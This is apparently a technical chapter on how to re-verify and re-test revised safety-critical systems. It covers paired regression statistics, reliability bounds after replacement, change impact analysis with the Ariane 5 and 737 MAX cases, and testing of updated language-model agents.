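Testing whether the new version is better than the old one is often easier than measuring the new version's failure rate. The most efficient way is to run both through the same scenarios, with the same weather, traffic and sensor noise, so that differences due to chance largely cancel out.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 scenarios. The old version fails 12 and the new one fails 9, which looks like a reduction of a quarter. But the pairs contain more information than the totals:

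| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 982 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 9 | 3 |

The new version corrected nine failures and introduced six. The other 985 scenarios had the same result with both versions, so they do not help decide which is better.

If the change made no difference overall, each of the 15 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of six or fewer heads in 15 tosses is

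(1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365 + 3,003 + 5,005) / 2¹⁵ = 9,949 / 32,768 ≈ 0.304

An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the engineers double the figure and get a p-value of about 0.61. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 61% of the time, so the test does not show an improvement. With 15 changed results, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3 for a p-value below 0.05. If the true proportions were the same as in this sample, the engineers would need roughly 13,000 scenarios to have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

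The test does not show that the two versions are equally safe either, and it does not measure how serious each failure is, so a pass at 490 feet counts the same as a collision. The engineers should examine the six regressions one at a time, whatever the p-value. If all six happened when the new Planner took a short cut through the same busy air corridor, they have probably found a fault they can correct. After correcting it, they need new scenarios for the next comparison, because a designer can easily fit a program to 1,000 known cases.

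The two runs in a matched pair can meet different conditions even when they share a seed, the starting value that determines a simulator's sequence of random numbers. Simulators usually draw their random events from this sequence, so if the new version takes one extra sensor reading, every later draw shifts by one place and the weather may differ. Using separate sequences for the weather, the traffic and each sensor prevents this.

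### Searching for failures that only the new version has

Testing on random scenarios is an inefficient way to find rare regressions. If one scenario in 100,000 makes the new version fail where the old one succeeded, 1,000 paired runs have about a 1% chance of including such a scenario.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for these cases deliberately in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They worked on validating ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Both ACAS X and TCAS warn pilots about nearby aircraft and advise them how to avoid a collision.

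The method treats the surroundings as an opponent that controls disturbances such as sensor errors and the other aircraft's movements. At each step of a simulated encounter, a reinforcement-learning program selects the next disturbance. It tries many sequences, learns from the results, and concentrates on the sequences that seem to lead towards a near mid-air collision.

The program also has to favour likely disturbances. Almost any system will fail in a sufficiently strange scenario. For example, no driver can avoid a car that swerves into their lane at the last moment. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the disturbances, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states in which they occur, the search looks for the failure with the largest value of

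ln P(path) = ln p(x₁ | s₁) + ln p(x₂ | s₂) + …

A sequence of small, plausible errors can score better than one bizarre event. The program doesn't need access to the simulator's internals, because it can choose disturbances by setting the seeds of the random number generator.

To compare two versions, Lee and colleagues run two simulators in parallel with the same disturbances and search for the largest difference in outcome. They want to find a likely encounter in which the new system fails and the old one does not. They compared prototypes of ACAS X with the older TCAS this way and reported their findings to the developers. An average over many encounters can hide such failures, because a system may be safer overall and still fail in a few encounters that its predecessor handled.

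The search does not give a failure rate, because its scenarios are not a random sample. A search that finds no regressions also does not prove that there are none, since it may have missed the scenarios in which they occur. Its results also depend on the probabilities that the engineers assign to disturbances. If they underestimate how often a new sensor loses its signal, the search may miss the most important failures.

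### How much the old version's record counts

An aircraft that has flown safely for years has a record that no simulation campaign can match. The statistical methods above ignore that record after even a small correction, which seems wasteful. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does the same. Salako and colleagues explain that it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But it is hard to say how much less the old evidence should count after a change.

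Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give an answer for a replacement that is thought to be better. Suppose the old system is known to fail with probability p_A each time it has to act, and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as bad as the old one if that belief is right, and fails every time if it is wrong. Its expected probability of failure is therefore at most

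c · p_A + (1 − c) · 1 = 1 − c(1 − p_A)

If the old system fails once in 1,000 times and the assessor is 90% confident, the limit is

1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.1009

So the assessor can conclude only that the expected failure rate is at most about one in ten, which is 100 times worse than the old system's. Almost all of that bound comes from the 10% doubt about the change.

A modest number of tests removes most of that doubt, since a system that failed every time would be found out at once. Littlewood and colleagues repeat the calculation for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001, and again 90% sure that the new one is no worse:

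| Failure-free runs of the new system | Highest expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

After 1,000 runs, the new system has almost reached the old system's limit. Without the old system's record, those runs would give only 63% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the old record clearly helps.

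More tests hardly improve the result, because the assessor has claimed only that the new system is no worse than the old one, and the old one may be exactly as bad as its limit allows. To get a lower limit, the assessor needs stronger evidence about the old system. If the assessor believes there is an even chance that the old system has no faults, the limit after 10,000 runs falls to 0.000037. That belief may be reasonable for a small, thoroughly verified program, but it would be hard to defend for an aircraft that recognises intruders with a neural network.

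Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to apply everything known about the old system's failure rate to the new one and then update it with the new test results, even when the new system is certain to be better. In one of their examples, the worst-case estimate after 100,000 failure-free runs is 0.000026, while this shortcut gives about 0.000009. The shortcut assumes that if the old system was bad, the new one is equally bad, and the tests would soon expose it. But the new system may have improved just enough to get through the tests while still failing more often than the shortcut predicts. Good test results therefore lower the worst-case estimate more slowly than the shortcut suggests.

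The exact wording of the claim also matters. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) discusses a strange result from earlier work, in which more safe driving by the old version could eventually lower confidence in the new one. If the assessor says only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, all the doubt about that claim may lie in cases where the old version was exceptionally safe. Those cases become more likely the longer the old version runs without an accident.

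They avoid this with a stronger claim, called unconditional improvement. Whatever the old version's true failure rate, the new version's is no higher with probability φ. The claim suits adding an independent safety monitor, because the new version should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. It would be harder to justify for a completely new Planner, which might fail in different situations.

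With this claim, and some initial confidence that both versions meet a stricter target ε, a very long failure-free record for the old version gives a confidence of at least

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ ]

that the new version's failure rate is at most r, where n is the number of its own failure-free runs. If n is zero, the formula reduces to φ. Thus even a perfect and endless old record cannot by itself justify more confidence in the new version than the assessor has in the change. For example, if φ is 95%, r is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 failure-free runs of the new version raise the confidence from 95% to about 98%.

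The weak point in all these methods is the number for confidence in the change. Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar corrections have made things worse, or on formal analysis of both versions, but they knew of no assessor who had put a figure on it. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that uncertainty about a change often outweighs everything the old data can contribute. A proof that the new Executive is a refinement of the old one would be a good reason for a high figure, but it would not remove doubt about the sensors and flight controls.

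When the evidence is still too weak for full service, an operator can introduce the new version gradually. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) propose seeking confidence only about a limited period ahead, then using safe operation in that period to justify a longer one. A revised aircraft might begin with a few flights in quiet airspace. These flights carry some risk, but there are few of them, and they give engineers the real measurements they need to check that the simulator is accurate for the new design.

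## Deciding which checks a change requires

Before engineers repeat a proof or a set of simulated flights, they have to work out which results a change has affected, usually through change impact analysis. They list what changed, trace each change to the requirements, assumptions and evidence connected with it, and decide what to do about each item they reach.

### Tracing a change to the evidence

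The list of changes should come from comparing the two versions of the system, because a designer's description may leave out an edit that seemed unimportant. It should also include changes outside the agent, such as a new route or a new regulation.

Engineers can trace which results a change affects only if someone has recorded what each result depends on. For a model check, that means the exact program, environment model and formula, plus the assumptions that connect the model to the aircraft. For simulated flights, it means the simulator's version, the scenarios and the conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with reality.

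Each item of evidence then receives one of three marks:

- **Valid:** the result still applies, and the record explains why.
- **Repeat:** the check is still suitable, but engineers have to run it again with the details of the revised system.
- **Replace:** the old check leaves out something that now matters, so engineers need a different formula, model or test.

Suppose the manufacturer of VEC123 replaces its traffic sensor with a cheaper camera and a neural network, which detect other aircraft at 13,800 feet. The new sensor sends the same on-off collision alert as the old one. The analysis might look like this:

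| Existing evidence | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the aircraft never taxies without clearance | valid | The proof does not involve the traffic sensor. |
| Proof that every alert leads to avoidance | valid | In the environment model, alerts can start and stop at any time, so the model covers any pattern the camera produces. |
| Check of the 500-foot separation | repeat | The check covered only sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet. |
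| Comparison of the environment model with the simulator | repeat | Avoidance now starts when the aircraft are closer together. |
| Calculation that the aircraft avoids intruders on 87% of paths | repeat | The calculation assumed a sensor that recognises 95% of intruders. |
| Laboratory tests of the old sensor | replace | A camera can fail in conditions that did not affect the old sensor, such as glare. |

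One pass through the list may not be enough. If the new comparison with the simulator reveals an error in the environment model, the engineers have to correct the model and reconsider every other result that relies on it. They repeat the pass until it changes no marks.

A revision can also affect parts that nobody meant to change. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, point out that a change to a machine-learning component may call for extra protection in the guards around it. For example, a guard designed for the old sensor might intervene too late because the camera has a shorter range.

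The "valid" marks need the most careful review. Repeating a check unnecessarily wastes time, but if engineers wrongly mark a result as valid, nobody will look at it again.

### Five changes to an aircraft agent

The table applies the same reasoning to five common changes.

| Change | Re-verification? | Re-validation? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new plan | Yes, with an environment model that can trigger the plan | Yes | The plan may prevent other plans from running, and a proof about decisions does not show how the aircraft flies when it carries them out. |
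| A retuned autopilot | Only for checks that model the aircraft's motion | Yes | The agent makes the same decisions, but the aircraft may carry them out differently. |
| A new sensor | If its messages differ, or if a check depends on its range or accuracy | Yes | The agent may now have false or late beliefs about its surroundings. |
| A new rule | Yes, unless the new formula follows from one already proved | If the rule concerns physical performance, or if the agent has to change to obey it | The old proof concerns the old rule. |
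| A new operating area | If the area brings new inputs or local rules | Yes | The traffic, terrain and weather may differ from those in the old scenarios. |

A new rule can require new simulations even if the aircraft stays the same. Suppose a regulator raises the minimum separation from 500 to 900 feet. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the revised environment model for VEC123 gave a separation of 929 feet, but in the simulator the aircraft passed at 820 feet. Both results satisfy the old rule. Under the new rule, the model checker would still report that the aircraft complies, even though it would violate the rule in the simulator.

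A new operating area is easy to overlook as a change because nobody has edited anything. Suppose an operator moves VEC123 from the coast to a region where it flies at 8,000 feet. The air there is about 21% less dense than at sea level, so the aircraft moves about 13% faster at the same airspeed indicator reading, and its turns are about 27% wider at the same bank angle. The Executive would still decide to avoid an intruder at the right moment, but the engineers would need new evidence that the turn leaves enough room.

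The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when engineers do not trace the effects of a change far enough. These accidents involved conventional control software rather than AI agents, but the developers faced the same question of which earlier evidence still applied.

### Ariane 5: old software on a new trajectory

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

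The failure developed as follows:

1. Before lift-off, a function in the software aligns the unit. On Ariane 4, this function also ran for about 40 seconds of the flight, which made it possible to restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this, but the developers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.
2. The function calculates a number related to horizontal velocity and converts it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
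3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as quickly as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large to convert.
4. The software responded to the error by shutting down the unit's computer. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.
5. The main computer interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

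A proof that the old and new software were equivalent would not have prevented the Ariane 5 accident, because the important change was in the trajectory. The software contained a limit that Ariane 4 never reached in the first 40 seconds of flight.

The developers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had used trajectory data to test this belief. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

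The reasons for leaving the three variables unprotected were hard to find in a large body of documentation, and the Board found no direct reference to them in the source code. An engineer could therefore have listed "new trajectory" as a change and still missed its connection with the limit. The Board recommended that the developers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also wanted them to give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

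Tracing the change to the requirements might also have prevented the accident. The alignment function ran after lift-off only to allow a quick restart of the countdown. Ariane 5 no longer had that requirement, so the developers could have switched the function off.

They also missed a chance to find the problem in simulation. They ran many simulations of the complete flight, but used specially written software in place of the real inertial reference system. They had originally planned to include the real unit but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the unit fully tested on its own and partly because the test equipment could not supply signals as precise as those in flight.

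The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests or previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for Ariane 5. It would have preferred a less precise simulation that included the real unit. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The European Space Agency accepted the recommendations. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include switching off the alignment function after lift-off, testing the unit's electronics with real trajectories and deliberately overlapping successive tests. Without overlap, a team at one level of testing may assume that another level has covered a gap.

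The Board attributed the accident to specification and design errors in the unit's software. Le Lann (1996) disagreed and, in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treated it as a case study in system engineering. The dispute matters for change impact analysis because engineers who reviewed only the software could find the unprotected conversion and still miss that the rocket's new trajectory made it dangerous.

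### The 737 MAX: a function that became more powerful

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier version of the 737. The MAX included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the aircraft's nose without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS activated on two 737 MAX flights that crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019.

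Boeing introduced MCAS to improve the 737 MAX's handling in tight, high-speed turns. During flight testing, it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the largest movement that MCAS could command rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian investigators found that the new limit was much higher than the original safety assessment had specified.

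The increase also made an assumption about pilots more important. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chartered a review by specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, known as the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that the safety reasoning allowed pilots four seconds to recognise and respond to an unwanted activation. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

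0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

The designers expected pilots to manage a movement of this size. But if the pilots did not respond, MCAS could keep moving the stabilizer for about 9.3 seconds before reaching its limit of 2.5 degrees. With a limit of 0.6 degrees and the same speed, it would have stopped after about 2.2 seconds, before the assumed four-second reaction time was over, so that assumption would not have affected how far a single activation moved the stabilizer. The higher limit made the movement depend on how quickly the pilots responded.

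JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times. It cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer to recognize and react to an event, even when they expected it.

A pilot's use of the electric trim could also reset MCAS, which could then activate again. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that Boeing's simulator tests for its hazard assessment had never included MCAS moving the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. As a result, Boeing had not evaluated the combined effects of repeated activations on the flight deck. On the Indonesian flight, the force needed on the control column eventually exceeded 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

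The hazard assessment also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the design. Regulators sort failures into four classes by severity. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) gives the usual limits as one minor failure in 1,000 flight hours, one major failure in 100,000, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one catastrophic failure in a billion.

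Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". KNKT explains that this class did not require two detailed types of failure analysis, one of which could have shown the danger of relying on a single sensor. MCAS took the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from only one sensor at a time. KNKT concluded that if Boeing had considered the failure more severe, it should have avoided this design.

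The investigations suggest that Boeing did some reassessment. KNKT refers to an updated analysis that Boeing did not document in the stabilizer safety assessment. JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments, and that some certification documents never described the extension to low speeds.

According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data FAA* (2020), the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told investigators that they did not.

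Some tests also used figures that did not represent MCAS. One certification test examined how the aircraft handles after the stabilizer has moved for three seconds. Boeing based it on a trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which moves the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's rate, it would have moved 0.81 degrees, about a third more. A change impact analysis that traced the rate to this test would have marked the result "repeat".

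JATR also found that the engineering simulator it used for its review did not reproduce the forces on the manual trim wheel, which pilots may have to turn if they cannot use the electric trim. Anyone who used the simulator to test a new procedure for an MCAS failure could have underestimated how hard the wheel was to turn.

The FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated activations and the amount of movement as separate safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. A manufacturer that corrected only one of them would still have had to show what effects the other two could have.

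### What aviation rules require after a change

The FAA certified the 737 MAX under its Changed Product Rule, which covers new versions of already approved aircraft. The manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any areas affected by the change, comply with the regulations. It does not have to reassess unaffected areas. The rule also determines which edition of each regulation applies, and some of the editions used for the 737 MAX dated from 1967.

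In principle, this is the same selective approach as change impact analysis, and its success depends on who decides what counts as affected and how they decide. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes a later finding that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not concentrate on it.

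JATR concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule. It found the process effective for separate, well-defined changes, but inadequate for assessing cumulative effects, interactions between systems and effects on pilots. It recommended that manufacturers evaluate how every change affects the aircraft as a whole, including its crew and maintenance staff, and do more analysis for changes with larger effects.

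Retuning an unmanned aircraft's autopilot could affect collision avoidance even if the engineers changed only a few numbers in the flight control system. Several small changes could also matter together. A slightly slower turn and a slightly shorter sensor range might each leave enough separation alone but together bring the aircraft too close to an intruder.

Patchett and colleagues explain that paragraph 1301 of the European certification specifications requires equipment to suit its intended function and work properly once installed. This is meant to stop manufacturers from using systems from other vehicles without proper modification and new certification. Safe service in one vehicle is therefore not enough to justify using the same equipment in another. An earlier form of MCAS had flown on a Boeing tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed enough that JATR thought Boeing should have clearly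 presented it to the FAA as new.

The Changed Product Rule can preserve far more evidence than IEC 61508, the general safety standard discussed earlier, but it depends on correctly judging which areas a change affects.

Patchett and colleagues note that DO-178C, the main guidance document for airborne software, also allows for formal proof in a supplement on formal methods. They argue that engineers must still test the abstractions in a proof, because nobody can model the real world exactly.

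### When a full set of checks delays a safety fix

One objection to strict rules about change is that they may make aircraft less safe. If every correction requires months of tests, a manufacturer may leave a known fault in service or save several corrections for one large update. Large updates are harder to analyse because the changes can interact.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend comparing the risk of updating a system with the risk of not updating it. Here is an invented example. The old version of an aircraft has a fault that causes a serious failure once in 10,000 flights, and the fleet makes 200 flights a day. A full set of checks on the correction takes 30 days, while a selective set takes three. If the operator waits for the full set, the fleet makes another 5,400 flights with the fault, and the expected number of failures is

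5,400 × 1/10,000 = 0.54

Suppose the correction removes the old fault, but there is a 5% chance that it has introduced a new one that only the full checks would find. If the new fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 flights, the expected number of failures over the same period is

5,400 × 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 0.27

The operator should then install the correction early and complete the remaining checks while the aircraft are in service. But if the new fault would cause a failure once in 100 flights, the expected number rises to 2.7, and waiting would be safer. The operator could also ground the fleet or restrict it to flights on which the old fault is harmless.

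The 5% is the weak point in the calculation. Engineers can justify a low figure only if they can explain why the skipped checks are unlikely to find anything. Repeating only some of the checks therefore requires a written argument that others can challenge.

### A written argument for repeating less

Engineers often present such an argument as a safety case, which connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the part about changes into three claims: the agreed changes are adequate, the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation has adequate arrangements for managing change. Their templates also include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it.

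The table below applies this structure to the correction that made VEC123's Executive delete an old fuel reading. The correction is real, but the safety case is an illustration.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the reading is the right change. | A list of every requirement that involves the fuel level | Property 18 may require the belief that the correction deletes. |
| The corrected Executive obeys the four properties that mention the fuel level. | New model checks of the fuel-deletion rule and properties 17, 18 and 19 | The environment model may supply fuel readings at the wrong times. |
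| The results for the other 19 properties remain valid. | A search of the program for plans that depend on a fuel belief | A plan may no longer run because the belief is missing. |
| The corrected aircraft responds properly when fuel is low. | Simulated arrivals at Sumburgh with too little fuel | The simulator may underestimate fuel use in bad weather. |
| Every result belongs to the version named in the safety case. | A record of the program, formula and environment model for each check | Someone may have copied a result from an earlier version. |

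The third row contains the argument for skipping checks, but a property can depend on the fuel belief without mentioning it. For example, a plan that contacts air traffic control might run only when the Executive has a belief about its fuel level. Deleting the reading could then stop this plan and break a rule about radio contact. If the search finds such a plan, the engineers have to add the radio rule to the checks they repeat. They should also look for plans that run only when a belief is absent, since the correction could make those run for the first time.

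When checks are quick, like VEC123's, engineers can repeat them all without having to justify repeating only some. That justification is more worthwhile when evidence is slow or expensive to collect, such as from flights with a real aircraft.

The argument is also harder to make for a neural network. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest treating machine-learning components separately from conventional ones, because changes to a learned component may be hard to trace to particular requirements. They would compensate with more testing, including regression tests to show that a retrained component still performs as well as the old one. Engineers should state any remaining doubts in the safety case.

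Introducing a revised agent gradually can provide more evidence, but different versions will then operate at the same time, and their interactions also need checking. For example, two aircraft from the same fleet might meet head-on while running different avoidance programs. If the engineers have simulated only encounters between identical versions, they do not know whether the two programs will choose compatible turns.

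Some systems change too often for engineers to write a new argument each time. For these, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring and limits within which parameters may change. Engineers might show that an autopilot is safe for any turn rate between two and three degrees a second, then allow technicians to adjust it within that range. A setting of 1.9 degrees a second would require a new analysis. So would a new sensor or a faster aircraft, because the original range may be unsafe with either.

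## Updates to agents built on language models

The Executive in the aircraft studies is a list of plans that an engineer can read and a model checker can run. An agent built on a language model has no such list. A neural network decides what the agent does next by producing text, and developers steer it largely through written instructions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, divides an agent of this kind into four parts:

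- the prompt, which contains its instructions and goals
- the tools it can use, such as a search engine or a payment system
- the language model, including its exact version and settings
- the orchestration code, which passes text between the model and the tools and controls the order of the steps

A change to any of these produces a revised system. Bhardwaj considers it infeasible to model check such an agent as a whole. Model checking would require an explicit description of the agent's states, and there are effectively infinitely many when each state includes natural language. The model's output is also partly random, so the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

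Many applications use a model that runs on another company's servers. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new version from the provider can change an application's behaviour when nobody has edited the application. An engineer who starts a change impact analysis by comparing the old and new code would find nothing to trace. Bhardwaj describes a customer support agent that sends 93% of requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model. He presents this as typical but does not document a specific case.

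### What a proof can still cover

Engineers can still prove some properties of an agent built on a language model if the proof, like the one for the guard described earlier, covers every action the agent could propose. They then do not need to describe how the model decides.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to industrial process plants. When equipment fails, a language model proposes a way to recover. A separate validator then checks that the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one, that the pumps and valves in the proposal exist, and that their settings suit the new state. If the validator rejects the proposal, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a limited number of failed attempts, a conventional safety procedure takes over.

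These rules amount to a policy on how the model may use its tools. The validator is an ordinary program, so engineers could prove that it enforces the policy, and the proof would still hold after a change of model. However, the policy may be incomplete. Vyas and colleagues note that a check of this kind can approve a target temperature that the cooling system is too heavily loaded to reach. To catch such errors, the validator has to simulate the plant's response.

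Engineers can also verify code that a language model has written, since the code is an ordinary program. The proof covers only that code, so if a newer model rewrites it, engineers have to verify the new code or prove it equivalent to the old code.

A protocol for several agents is a harder case. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, studied agents that work at the same time, send one another messages and share resources. Each shared resource has a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time. If two agents each hold a lock that the other needs, both wait forever, which is called a deadlock. TraceFix, their system for preventing such failures, works as follows:

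1. A language model reads the task and lists the agents, the locks and the message channels between agents.
2. It writes a step-by-step protocol for each agent in a formal language.
3. A model checker explores every order in which the agents could act and every choice that the protocol leaves to them.
4. If the checker finds a violation, the language model uses the trace to correct the protocol, and the check runs again.
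5. When the check succeeds, TraceFix copies each agent's part of the protocol into its prompt.

For example, a reviewing agent may approve a draft or ask for changes. The checker follows both options in the protocol, even if the model would almost always approve, so the result doesn't depend on which model makes the choice.

The checker looks for deadlocks, locks that two agents hold at once, locks that no agent releases and messages that no agent reads. It does not check whether the agents do the task well, or whether they ever finish. Its search also assumes a limit on the number of messages waiting in each channel, normally three. Within these limits, all 48 of the researchers' test tasks eventually passed, 30 at the first attempt and the rest after at most four corrections. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every successful check took less than a minute.

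### When agents do not follow the protocol

While the agents work, a monitor blocks any message or lock that is not on the task's list. It does not enforce the order of the steps. Suppose the protocol tells two agents to take lock A before lock B:

1. Agent 1 takes lock A, as instructed.
2. Agent 2 takes lock B first, contrary to its prompt.
3. Agent 1 waits for lock B, and agent 2 waits for lock A.

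The monitor allows all of this because both locks are on the list. The agents deadlock even though the checker correctly found that the protocol has no deadlock.

Xia and colleagues measured how often such failures occur. They ran simulated versions of all 48 tasks under four arrangements, using the model GPT-5 mini:

| How the agents coordinate | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
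|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompts, without the monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator program handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| The agents discuss the work in a shared chat | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks under the monitor to agents taking steps in the wrong order. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, so it left some objectives unfinished in many runs.

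Since the model was the same in all four arrangements, the code and instructions around it caused the difference in results. A developer who replaces them cannot rely on the old test results, even if the model stays the same.

The researchers repeated the runs with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, and the same protocols. This was a downgrade, but it shows how changing a model can affect the evidence. The formal results were unaffected because they did not depend on the model. But the average share of objectives that the agents completed fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with the other two arrangements. The monitor blocked 2,350 invalid actions, up from 1,354.

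With the monitor or the mediator, no agent broke the rules on locks under either model. Engineers who change the model can therefore keep their evidence for a rule that a program enforces, as long as the agent can still reach the resource only through that program. They have to retest any rule that appears only in the prompt.

Verification still helped with rules that the monitor did not enforce. On 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues compared protocols that had passed the model checker with earlier versions that had not, using the same monitor for both. Deadlocks and livelocks occurred in 14.1% of runs with the verified protocols and 31.1% of runs with the earlier versions.

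### Testing whether the new version is worse

AgentAssay is Bhardwaj's framework for testing what nobody can prove. Each test has an input, a way to judge the result and a required pass rate. The framework runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate, then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is at or above the required rate.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is below the required rate.
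- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes rates on both sides, so the agent needs more runs.

Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes.

To compare a new version with an old one, the framework looks for a drop in the pass rate that is statistically significant and also larger than a minimum set in advance. The second condition prevents a trivial drop from blocking a release. If the old pass rate is p, the new one is q and the difference is δ, the number of runs needed for each version is

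n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates that the engineers accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop, they are 1.645 and 1.282. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the engineers need

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1² ≈ 214.2

or 215 runs of each version. Bhardwaj's examples use about 100 runs for a drop of this size, which is too few by his own formula.

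His rule can also miss a drop as large as its minimum. If the true drop and the minimum are both 10 points, the measured drop will be below the minimum about half the time, however many runs there are, and the verdict will then be "inconclusive" instead of "fail". Engineers who want to catch a 10-point drop should set a lower minimum, such as five points.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose engineers want to distinguish an acceptable pass rate of 90% from an unacceptable one of 80%. They keep a running score that starts at zero. Each success lowers it by ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.118, and each failure raises it by ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.693. With the same error rates as before, the agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. An agent that succeeds in its first 20 runs therefore passes, but each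 failure cancels about six successes. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% needs about 54 runs on average.

Bhardwaj tested the framework on agents for online shopping, customer support and programming, using five language models and 7,605 runs at a total cost of $227. A check with a fixed 100 runs cost 29 cents on average, while the sequential test stopped after 22 runs and cost 6 cents. But the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, and a successful sequential test is shortest when no run fails, so the test would save less on an agent that fails occasionally.

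Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints", lists of numbers that summarise features of a run such as its steps and the length of its output. He reported that this method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass rates detected none. The figure is not the chance of catching a regression, because nobody had deliberately made the agents worse and a detected change could be harmless. For example, a new model might write longer answers that are equally good. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberate faults.

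Bhardwaj's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing records of earlier runs without running the agent. He acknowledges that these records cannot show how a new version behaves, although they can show which tools the tests have used. Engineers can still reuse the old version's results as the baseline, so they only have to run the new one.

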